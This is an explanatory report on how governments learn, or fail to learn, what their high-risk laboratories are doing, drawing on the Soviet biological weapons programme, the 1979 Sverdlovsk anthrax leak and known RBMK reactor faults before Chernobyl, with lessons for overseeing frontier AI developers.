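# How much governments know about their own high-risk laboratories, and what this means for overseeing AI developers

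## What does it take for a government to know what a laboratory is doing?

Many governments own, fund or license laboratories that grow dangerous germs, design nuclear weapons or develop reactors, where an accident could kill large numbers of people. The ministers and legislators responsible for these laboratories seldom see the work and rely on what other people tell them. In several twentieth-century weapons and reactor programmes, they were told years late or were given a false account.

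Sometimes a government does not even have a list of the high-risk laboratories in its country. High-containment biological laboratories are built to hold germs that cause severe disease. In 2007 Representative Bart Stupak told a congressional hearing that nobody in the US federal government knew for certain how many of them the country had, let alone what research they did or whether they were safe. He also complained that federal money was paying for their spread, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

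Governments now face the same difficulty with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what these models can do or whether the companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). In early December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Congress has three more demanding proposals to consider. One would place government evaluators inside the companies,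 and the other two would leave the checking to independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Each of these plans rests on a guess about how much outsiders can learn about a laboratory, and nobody has long experience of trying this with AI. State laboratories are the closest precedent. Their work was technical, dangerous and hard for outsiders to judge. Their governments also had more power over them than any government now has over an AI company, because they owned the buildings, paid the staff and posted the guards. *Catching bugs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also looks to biology for a precedent, drawing lessons for AI from the US programme that licenses and inspects work on the most dangerous pathogens. Its conclusions are fairly positive about inspectors who have good training and outside advice,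 but less positive about how easily governments could copy the arrangement for AI.

### The reporting chain

US guidance for biological laboratories already sets out how to report accidents, as summarised in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Anyone who may have had contact with infectious material should immediately tell the occupational health provider, who should make sure that the supervisor and the safety staff know. Before any accident, the laboratory should also set up a "chain-of-notification" that includes laboratory officials, the institution's management and the relevant public authorities. The manual containing this guidance is not binding, and it does not mention ministers or legislators, who are the people who can stop a programme.

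The full reporting chain from the laboratory to the top of government has five steps. An event happens, somebody in the laboratory notices it, and that person tells the management. The management tells the supervising body, which is the ministry, agency or field office between the laboratory and the politicians. The supervising body then tells the political leaders (the ministers, presidents, cabinets and legislatures) who answer for the programme.

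A hypothetical case shows how news of an accident can stop at each step. In a state laboratory that grows a lethal bacterium, the seal on a centrifuge cracks and a fine mist escapes into the room. The machine finishes its run as usual and no instrument samples the air, so nobody learns of the leak. Suppose instead that a technician sees the wet rim. She wipes it dry and keeps quiet, because the last colleague who reported a spill lost a bonus. Or she reports it, and the director, who has a funding review the following week, logs it as routine maintenance. Or the director reports it honestly to the ministry, and an official there, who has assured the minister that the site is sound, counts it under "minor equipment faults" in a yearly table. Or the official telephones the minister that night, and the minister doesn't tell the public.

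In every version but the last, the minister hears nothing. She would also hear nothing if the laboratory had no accidents. A lack of reports at the top of a reporting chain is therefore very weak evidence of safety, unless the minister has a separate reason to think bad news would have reached her.

Small losses at each handover also compound. If each of the four handovers after an event succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 66% of events reach political leaders ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Leaders would never hear about a third of accidents, even though everyone involved is fairly reliable. The figure is only an illustration, because real handovers are not independent. Laboratory staff who are afraid to report an accident often work under ministry officials who are afraid to hear about it.

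Even when the chain works, information takes time to reach officials. The notification delay is the time between an event and when a given official learns of it, and it differs from one official to the next. In the invented case, a delay of a day would leave doctors time to treat the technician, but after a month the technician might be dead by the time the minister received an accurate report.

### Who knew, and who kept quiet

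The versions of the centrifuge story end in the same public ignorance, but they are different failures and call for different repairs.

If a seal in a laboratory cracks and nobody notices, the laboratory isn't concealing anything, because concealment means withholding or falsifying what one knows. Stricter rules on honesty would not reveal the crack, but air sampling might. If a technician or the director knows about the crack and keeps quiet, the laboratory is concealing it. Demanding more reports from the same director may then only produce more false entries, because self-reporting works only if the laboratory tells the authorities about its own failures. The government needs independent inspection by people whom the laboratory neither employs nor commands, and who can look for themselves.

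In the harder case of the official with the yearly table, the laboratory told the truth and the supervising body filtered it. Filtering need not be dishonest, since a ministry that receives hundreds of reports has to summarise them, and somebody has to decide what counts as minor. But a new inspector at the laboratory would help very little if the findings went to the same official.

If a minister knows what a laboratory is doing but doesn't tell the public, the reporting chain has worked and the government knows. Later accounts can easily mistake such cases for official ignorance, partly because "I was never told" is the most convenient thing for a minister to say in either case. Telling the two apart requires a dated record of who knew what. Secrecy makes such records hard to get and hard to interpret. Under compartmentation, a rule by which people learn only what their own task requires,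 a senior official in the chain may not know what the laboratory next door is making.

Political leaders may also prefer not to ask what a laboratory is doing. They can remain ignorant without anyone lying to them or suppressing a report, because they never request the figure that would oblige them to act. They can later say truthfully that they never saw it. This possibility fits badly into any scheme that classifies cases by who told whom. Historians will also find it harder to prove than a falsified log, because a decision not to ask rarely produces a document.

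### Patrols and alarms

Economists and political scientists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever wants a task done, and the agent is the person or body that does it on the principal's behalf. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, the political scientist McCubbins gives the everyday examples of people entrusting their health to a doctor and their children to a school, because the doctor and the school know things that they do not. But people who lack the doctor's knowledge also find it hard to check the doctor's work.

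On McCubbins's account, the principal loses out when the delegate can act without first asking for consent, the two want different things, and the principal has no effective way to check or reverse what the delegate has done. A secret laboratory can easily meet all three conditions. It runs its experiments before any minister hears of them, its director cares about next year's budget, and the minister can't tell a sound centrifuge from a bad one. The ministry is both the minister's delegate and the laboratory's principal, so a scandal at the laboratory also reflects badly on the ministry that was supposed to be watching it.

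*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways legislators can oversee an agency that knows more than they do, and political scientists still use the distinction. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators search for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *The Bureaucracy*, MIT lecture slides), all of which takes time and money. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, then wait for somebody to complain.

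The 1984 article was in part a defence of Congress. A legislature that seldom patrols may be overseeing agencies by relying on complaints, which takes fewer resources, and an agency that expects complaints may behave well before anyone makes one. McCubbins also argues that alarms usually serve politicians better than patrols do. A complaint shows that some voter cares about the problem, and the politician who settles it can claim the credit, whereas a problem found on patrol may not matter to any constituent.

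That argument also partly explains why some leaders prefer not to ask. A minister who inspects a secret laboratory and finds a fault now has a problem that is expensive to fix and that no voter has complained about.

Fire alarms depend on outsiders who can see what is happening and will speak up, so they suit an agency that pays pensions much better than they suit a laboratory. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call such people "sentinels" and warn that their interests shape what they report. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants them one. People also stop listening to a sentinel who complains about every minor problem. In the paper's analysis of elections, where the sentinel is often a rival candidate, the alarm works only if voters can check the claim with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused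 will call the claim fake, and many voters will believe it is.

A closed laboratory does badly on each count. Neighbours can't see inside, and staff who speak up risk their jobs and, in a weapons programme, prison. An outside scientist who hears a rumour has no way to check it. Legislators overseeing a secret laboratory have hardly any sources besides the laboratory itself, whereas McCubbins says those overseeing ordinary agencies get plenty of information from staff, lobbyists and citizens, and mainly struggle to judge whether it is accurate. Alarms also generally sound after somebody has been harmed, which is much less tolerable when a pathogen escapes than when a pension payment is late.

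With frontier AI developers, this problem arises from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can learn about a released model whether or not the company cooperates, because users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use, so only an employee who decides to talk can raise the alarm. Nuclear plants in the United States, which Kwon and Casper offer as a contrast, are under a nearly pure form of police patrol, because inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

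Patrols have a weakness too, because inspectors have to understand what they are looking at. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that governments are poorly placed to do most of this work for AI themselves, because the systems change fast and auditors need deep specialist knowledge and lasting access to private technical details. It favors mostly private auditors, with governments setting the baseline and supervising them. The paper may well be right about expertise, but using private auditors adds another delegate to the chain, and so another point at which information can fail to be passed on.

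### The concealments nobody has found

All the historical evidence on these questions shares a defect, because historians can study only the concealments that eventually failed. A laboratory that hid an accident and was never found out looks today like one with a clean record.

If $N$ concealments took place and a share $p$ of them was later discovered, there are $pN$ known cases. Ten known cases could mean that there were twelve concealments, most of which failed, or equally that there were a thousand, of which one in a hundred failed. We can't work out $p$ from the known cases alone. They also probably over-represent large accidents and fallen regimes, because concealments tend to fail when too many people fall ill, an insider defects, or a government collapses and its archives open.

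The record is also biased in the other direction. If a technician reports a fault, the director passes the report on, and the ministry has the fault repaired within the week, there is unlikely to be a public inquiry or a book about it. Successful reporting leaves so few records that we can't calculate a success rate from a collection of famous failures. Calculating any rate also requires a total, and Stupak said in 2007 that the government did not have one for American high-containment laboratories. Kwon and Casper see a related gap in the current rules for AI, because incident reports cover failures but not the ordinary operations that came before them, so regulators have no baseline for judging whether something is going wrong.

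So we can't use these cases to estimate how often laboratories deceive their governments. Where the documents are good, the cases can show at which step information stopped being passed on, who withheld it, what that person stood to lose and how long the silence lasted. A single well-documented case can also disprove a general belief. If a government owned a laboratory, paid for it, surrounded it with soldiers and still did not know what had happened inside, then ownership and guards are not enough to keep a government informed.

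## What did Soviet leaders know about their biological weapons laboratories?

The Soviet state owned its biological weapons laboratories, picked their staff and put KGB officers inside them. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and then ran a secret weapons programme for another twenty years. Papers from the programme's last years leave little doubt that several senior ministers knew about it and helped to hide it. It is less clear how much Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985 to 1991, knew. His officials misled him about the programme, and he denied its existence to foreign leaders.

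### Who was allowed to know

Soviet work on germ weapons began in 1928, but the programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention dates from the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a very large expansion. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name and made some medicines and veterinary products as cover. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the programme's staff at about 65,000, of whom some 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. The defence ministry's 15th Directorate funded and supervised Biopreparat and was also the customer for the weapons.

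Very few people supervised the 15th Directorate. The Military-Industrial Commission oversaw the development of every Soviet weapon, and under Gorbachev the defence industry answered to Lev Zaikov, a member of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. In slides for a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, Leitenberg attributes policy on biological weapons to the directorate, the commission and two or three people on the Central Committee's staff. No parliamentary committee checked their work. Even in secret papers, officials wrote of "special problems" instead of naming the weapons.

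Lower down, the programme used cover stories, which insiders called legends, to limit what staff knew. Most people at a Biopreparat institute were told that it did civilian research. Those with a higher clearance were told that it worked on defences against germ weapons, and only those with a third clearance learned that it was developing weapons. At Vector, the programme's main virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that third clearance. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, describes a further level for people who could see how some of the weapons projects fitted together.

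People probably guessed more than they were cleared to know. New recruits noticed the heavy security at nearby buildings and the odd rule against talking to scientists in the next laboratory. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone very inexperienced could have failed to see what the work was for. It is easier to believe that people knew little about the treaty. *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, announced that the Convention had come into force but did not print its first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy existing stocks. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, later told interviewers that for a long time he did not know his work broke the treaty, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). Scientists at the military institutes did hear about the treaty, but were assured that the Americans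 were cheating too.

Secrecy also kept laboratory managers from learning about decisions made above them. The Politburo, the Central Committee and the military's General Staff made the big decisions, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to hear about them. Almost everyone who has talked about the programme came from Biopreparat, so historians have mostly second-hand testimony about the top of the reporting chain.

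Scientists who objected had nobody to tell. Censors read every newspaper before it went to print, the KGB watched the staff, and many scientists feared what would happen to them if they resigned. The programme had nothing like the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz describe, and political leaders could learn about it only through the directorate, the commission or the KGB.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

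In April 1979, people in the southern districts of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals. Compound 19, a military microbiology institute, stood just north of these districts. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the bacterium had escaped from the compound on 2 April.

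The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Around 10 April a regional commission that included the Soviet deputy minister of health took charge, so news of the outbreak had reached a ministry in Moscow within about eight days of the release. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, by which time at least 14 people on Meselson's case list had died. If anyone at the compound had realised on 2 April what had escaped, they could have warned the hospitals nine days before the diagnosis was confirmed. Officials there maintained in later interviews that they knew of no escape.

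The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and guards at checkpoints seized and burned it. Clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The Soviet government gave the same explanation abroad for more than a decade. In March 1980 its news agency, Tass, answered American accusations with an article called "A Germ of Lying". The outbreak has been nicknamed "biological Chernobyl", after the reactor accident that Soviet officials also tried at first to cover up.

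The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records. It reportedly destroyed most of the hospital files, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents. Partly for this reason, estimates of the death toll range from 64 to about a thousand. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths. Their figure is the best supported, because names on an official list largely matched the graves and autopsy notes. It may still be too low, because the researchers did no interviews inside Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived.

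It is not certain what went wrong in the building. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), drawing on people involved in the programme, reports that maintenance workers failed to replace a filter in an air vent. A retired general instead told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that someone had started work early in the morning without switching on the safety filters. Meselson, interviewed for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, did not know whether either story was true.

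We also can't be sure who told Moscow what. Meselson believes that the lie began at Compound 19, because a general who had just killed dozens of Soviet citizens would be unlikely to tell his superiors. This is a reasonable guess based on motive. If it is right, the first failure was the laboratory's concealment, and the health officials who warned people about meat may have believed what they were saying. But the military leadership probably found out before long. American intelligence analysts found signs that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city that spring, although his hosts may not have told him the truth.

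Boris Yeltsin, then the Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region, left two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In an interview quoted by Wampler and Blanton, he said he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov had telephoned Ustinov, the defence minister, and ordered the plant scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had been done, but later learned that the work had moved to another region. When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, the first reason he gave was that nobody had asked him. According to Meselson, however, Yeltsin wrote in a book that he asked Andropov for the cause of the outbreak and never heard back. The first account implies that Yeltsin, Andropov and Ustinov all knew about the weapons work, while the second implies that a regional Party chief could not find out why people in his own city had died. By the time Yeltsin gave these accounts,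 he had good reason to blame the KGB and the army.

### How outsiders established the cause

Meselson, a Harvard biologist, first looked at the outbreak in 1980 at the CIA's request. He thought the meat story was at least plausible. New cases had appeared for about six weeks, and the textbooks of the time gave anthrax an incubation period of days, so a single passing cloud seemed a poor explanation. An American physicist living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual, even though he drove his children to school every weekday. When Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, Meselson found it credible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The Soviet government kept foreign investigators out of the city throughout these nine years. Meselson was able and independent, but he was working largely from evidence that the Soviet side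 had selected, and he leaned towards the wrong answer.

American intelligence agencies were right that anthrax had escaped from the compound, but the CIA also reported around 1980 that soldiers had handled almost the whole response to the outbreak. Meselson's team later found that the military had taken little or no part in the medical work.

The Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, and Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992. The KGB had taken the medical records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist on the team, led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. The team also read gravestones and used local pathologists'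 notes on 42 autopsies.

The researchers used the interviews mainly to find out where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked, and they marked each one's probable daytime location on a map. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a strip about four kilometres long from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived inside it. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther out along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

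Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside it. The classes started on 2 April, so these men had probably not breathed in the bacterium before that date. Wind records from the city's airport show that, between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings.

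Bad meat would not produce a pattern like this. Older experiments on animals had also shown that anthrax can take weeks to develop after it is inhaled, which removed Meselson's original objection. The map could not show what work was under way in the compound that day. Meselson's estimate of the amount released was small enough to fit defensive research, which the treaty allowed, but American intelligence analysts thought far more had been released.

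### The Katayev documents

We know what ministers said to each other about the laboratories mainly because Vitaly Katayev, an engineer on the Central Committee's staff and a deputy to Zaikov, kept thousands of pages of working papers. The papers are now at the Hoover Institution in California, and Hoffman (2010) published a selection of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

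The documents Hoffman published begin shortly after Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and expected awkward questions. A draft note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level discussion of how to answer questions about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The officials decided to keep saying that it had natural causes, although the note contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved. So by that date at the latest, people at the centre of government had reason to doubt the official explanation.

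On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed being slightly more open. It sent 15 people a draft resolution under which the government would tell the West that it was still investigating Sverdlovsk and offer to exchange some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that exchanging information would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The second objection would have held even if there had been an accident, because any new candour would expose the government's long-standing denials.

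The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov apologised for "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and removed the passage. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" such information, even though only 15 people had received the draft.

The Foreign Ministry was used to having information withheld from it. According to Meselson, the Soviet Union had to report the location of its high-containment laboratory in Sverdlovsk to the United Nations, but the Defence Ministry would not give Soviet diplomats the coordinates. One of the diplomats took Meselson out onto a porch in Geneva and asked him for them. Meselson had the coordinates from the CIA and passed them on.

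On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest, saying that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons programme. Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze is dated 15 May.

In the three-page letter, Zaikov admitted to President Gorbachev that the programme existed. He wrote that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had twelve "recipes" for biological weapons and the means of using them. But Hoffman describes the letter as a very selective account of the programme's history and activities, and Leitenberg writes in his slides that it contained some disinformation. Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing. But the United States had announced the end of its programme in 1969 and had destroyed its stocks by 1972. According to Leitenberg, Soviet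 intelligence never found any later American weapons work.

Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials lied to the world, to each other and to their president. Zaikov was certainly in a position to know the truth about the Soviet programme, since he oversaw the whole military industry and Leitenberg lists him among the four people who knew everything about the programme. But he may have believed what he wrote about the American programme. For a time after 1969, the FBI and the US Army falsely told Moscow, through a spy it trusted, that American weapons work had continued in secret. Leitenberg thinks this had no effect on Soviet decisions, since the Central Committee papers never mention it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the history Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas, reports a more cautious view, that the deception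 may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

Other officials passed on statements they knew were false. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the reply to the ambassadors' protest, and Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibekov later defected, took the name Ken Alibek, and wrote in his memoir that the whole reply was a lie.

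Shevardnadze also knew that the denials were false. On 17 May, two days after the date on Zaikov's letter, he took the American secretary of state, James Baker, sightseeing in Zagorsk, where the military had one of its three main biological weapons institutes. In the car, Baker handed him a paper on the Soviet programme. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that he "didn't think it could be so" but would check.

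At the end of July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's next answer. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In both, Shevardnadze was also to tell Baker that the government was considering criminal penalties for breaking the Convention, and that Americans could visit any site they had named. Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs as an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell.

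Whatever Gorbachev knew, his foreign minister, his defence minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry all knew about the concealment and helped to plan it.

### Was Gorbachev deceived?

Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before 15 May 1990 is unclear. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme. Both worked from Katayev's papers.

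Leitenberg's best evidence is a Politburo discussion in November 1986. Negotiators were then working on a chemical weapons treaty that might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites, and the Politburo began planning to destroy the biological stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. The work was supposed to take 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions, and destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Gorbachev headed the Politburo, and it is hard to see how he could have missed a discussion that ran for more than three years.

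Smithson goes further and says that in the winter of 1987 Gorbachev signed a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new weapons and production plants. If so, he was helping to direct the programme. But Smithson's account of these decisions relies heavily on Alibek's memoir. Although Alibek had wider access than almost anyone else in Biopreparat, Leitenberg's slides dispute some of what he said about a missile project, so his account of the plan is weaker evidence than the papers from 1986.

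There is also good evidence that Gorbachev was deceived. Leitenberg, who is sure that Gorbachev knew about the weapons, also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and that the KGB controlled the information Gorbachev received. Both claims can be true, because Gorbachev could know that the weapons existed and still depend on the Defence Ministry to tell him how many there were, what the laboratories were working on and whether anyone had carried out his orders. Shevardnadze had a similar problem in 1990, when he had to make an effort to get more information before he could deal with Baker.

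The record is arguably too thin to settle the matter. Katayev's papers are only what one official happened to keep, and the official archives are closed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about ten years on research and wrote 900 pages, but they warn of large gaps. They could not even establish whom the Soviet military planned to use the weapons against.

The gaps matter much more for the years before May 1990 than for those after. Zaikov's letter that month gave Gorbachev a written, though slanted, admission that the programme existed, so from then on he knew about it. According to Leitenberg's slides, he hid this from foreign leaders, telling them first that he did not know but would find out, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. The 1986 discussion makes it very likely that he knew about the programme before the letter, but his personal part in expanding it remains unproven.

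Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to stop the programme mainly to political weakness. In 1990 and 1991 the Baltic republics were demanding independence, Soviet cities were short of food, and Gorbachev had come to depend on the KGB and the military, the organisations he would have had to confront to end the programme.

### Yeltsin's decree

Yeltsin came to power in Russia with better information. Late in 1991 one of his deputies gave him a good report on the programme, and the United States handed his foreign minister a CIA summary. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. On 11 April he ended the programme by decree and committed Russia to the Convention. In an interview that May he said some of his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him, but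 he had "outfoxed them".

Yeltsin left the same people in charge, however. He chose Anatoly Kuntsevich, from the old weapons establishment, to head the commission that was to oversee disarmament. He later promised the Americans and the British that he would dismiss Kuntsevich and three others from that establishment, but he dismissed none of them. Two of the four had advised him to continue the programme. As late as September 1992, Kuntsevich told a Russian newspaper that he doubted the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from the military site.

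The military soon appeared to be disobeying the decree. More people defected, and the American and British governments said that the programme was still running in September 1992, five months after Yeltsin had banned it. By January 1993 The Spectator (1993) was also reporting signs of disobedience. Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was going on.

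This is strong evidence that the decree did not stop the work at once, but it does not show how much continued or for how long. In September 1992 Russia signed an agreement with the United States and Britain that promised access to the Defence Ministry's laboratories. Its negotiators then argued over definitions and conditions until the talks ended in 1996, and foreign inspectors never saw the three main military sites. Leitenberg calls Yeltsin "essentially oblivious" and says that no outsider knows whether or when the programme ended. American officials were kinder until 1995, reporting in effect that Yeltsin wanted to comply but could not make it happen. On either view, Yeltsin knew about the programme and had banned it, but could not get his own Defence Ministry to show that it had stopped.

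### How the news came from abroad

Pasechnik defected while attending a scientific conference abroad. He had grown distressed about the weapons work and had repeatedly tried to move some of his institute's research to civilian uses. He told British intelligence about Biopreparat's size and ambitions, and Britain shared what he said with the United States. The two ambassadors raised it in Moscow in May 1990, about six and a half months after he left.

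A director's account of his own institute thus reached the Kremlin through the British and American governments. If Leitenberg is right about 1986, Gorbachev already knew the programme existed. But after the protest he could no longer avoid asking about it, because both governments were waiting for an answer. Once he asked, he had Zaikov's letter within about a day.

Foreign governments were also limited in how far they could press Soviet leaders. When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, Pasechnik had been talking for weeks, but Bush did not mention biological weapons. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times, but only in private, because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev at home. They obtained the first visits to Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and the visiting experts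 left more suspicious than they had arrived. The two governments were able to press Russia into the agreement of September 1992 only after another defector came forward, this time from Pasechnik's old institute.

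## Why did known reactor faults stop before they reached the government?

Years before Unit 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, engineers had found serious faults in that type of Soviet reactor and told other engineers. In the United States, the chemical company Du Pont ran the government's reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, which made material for nuclear weapons. Du Pont kept a list of the worst incidents there, but a former head of the agency that owned the reactors could not recall hearing about many of them.

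### How a reactor can speed up when it should slow down

A nuclear reactor works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons. The power holds steady if, on average, one neutron from each split causes another split. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most Western power reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator. If the water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction weakens.

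The Soviet RBMK, the reactor design used at Chernobyl, relied on graphite to slow neutrons and needed water only to carry away heat. The graphite kept slowing neutrons when the water boiled, but steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than liquid water. So when more water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, the power rose, and the extra heat boiled still more water. An American textbook described this in 1975 as "obviously not a desirable state of affairs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

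The effect depended on the state of the core. The fullest technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group that engineers usually call INSAG-7. INSAG-7 gives reactivity, the surplus in the neutron balance, in units of $\beta$, the small share of neutrons that emerge late, some of them many seconds after an atom splits. These delayed neutrons make a reactor respond slowly enough to control. If reactivity rises by more than $\beta$, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. In an RBMK with fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about $2\beta$, which is a safe response. In one that had been running long enough to need regular refuelling, the same loss would have raised it by $4\beta$ to $5\beta$. The design documents gave the effect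 of boiling as negative in both conditions.

In normal operation, other effects outweighed the boiling and kept the reactor stable, but they might not at low power with most of the control rods out.

The control rods also had a fault. They entered the core from above and absorbed neutrons, which slowed the reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel while the absorber was up. When an operator raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod started back down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the rod at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The absorber followed slowly, because a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

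Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and they named this effect the "positive scram". It was dangerous mainly when nearly all the rods were at the top and came down together.

The staff of Unit 4 put the reactor in that position on the night of 25 April, while preparing to test a turbine generator. The test plan called for 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30 megawatts, and the staff could bring it back only to about 200, with almost all the rods raised. They ran the test anyway, and four of the eight cooling pumps slowed down and more of the water turned to steam. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the alarms for a runaway rise in power came on, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

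Experts still disagree about whether the steam or the rods started the surge. The IAEA group thought the rods were probably decisive, but added that the answer hardly mattered, because the rods had a defect that could have destroyed the reactor.

### Who knew about the RBMK's faults

The first serious warning was an accident in 1975 at Unit 1 of the Leningrad power station. In hindsight, it indicated that a power surge in one part of an RBMK's large core could damage the reactor. The authorities responded with a rule on how much absorbing material, counted in rods, had to stay in the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to keep running with fewer than 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down with fewer than 15.

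The rule was sensible, but operators did not know how important it was for safety. At Chernobyl and other stations, they thought it was meant to keep power spread evenly through the core. They did not know that a low count also made the boiling effect much stronger, and nothing in the reactor's documentation warned them that it could cause the emergency shutdown to raise power instead of lowering it. The count was also hard to check, because the instruments that calculated it were about 50 metres from the control desk and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

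The Chernobyl staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Energy. The IAEA group blamed poor communication between the organisations that ran the stations. Chernobyl had its own warning in 1982, when fuel failed in Unit 1, but the two accidents led to very limited changes.

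Engineers discovered the positive scram in 1983, at the new Ignalina station in Lithuania. The chief design engineer for the RBMK told the other stations about it and promised to change the design, but never did. Nobody adopted the precautions he recommended for the operating instructions, and a plan to stop operators from raising the control rods all the way was never carried out. The IAEA group concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

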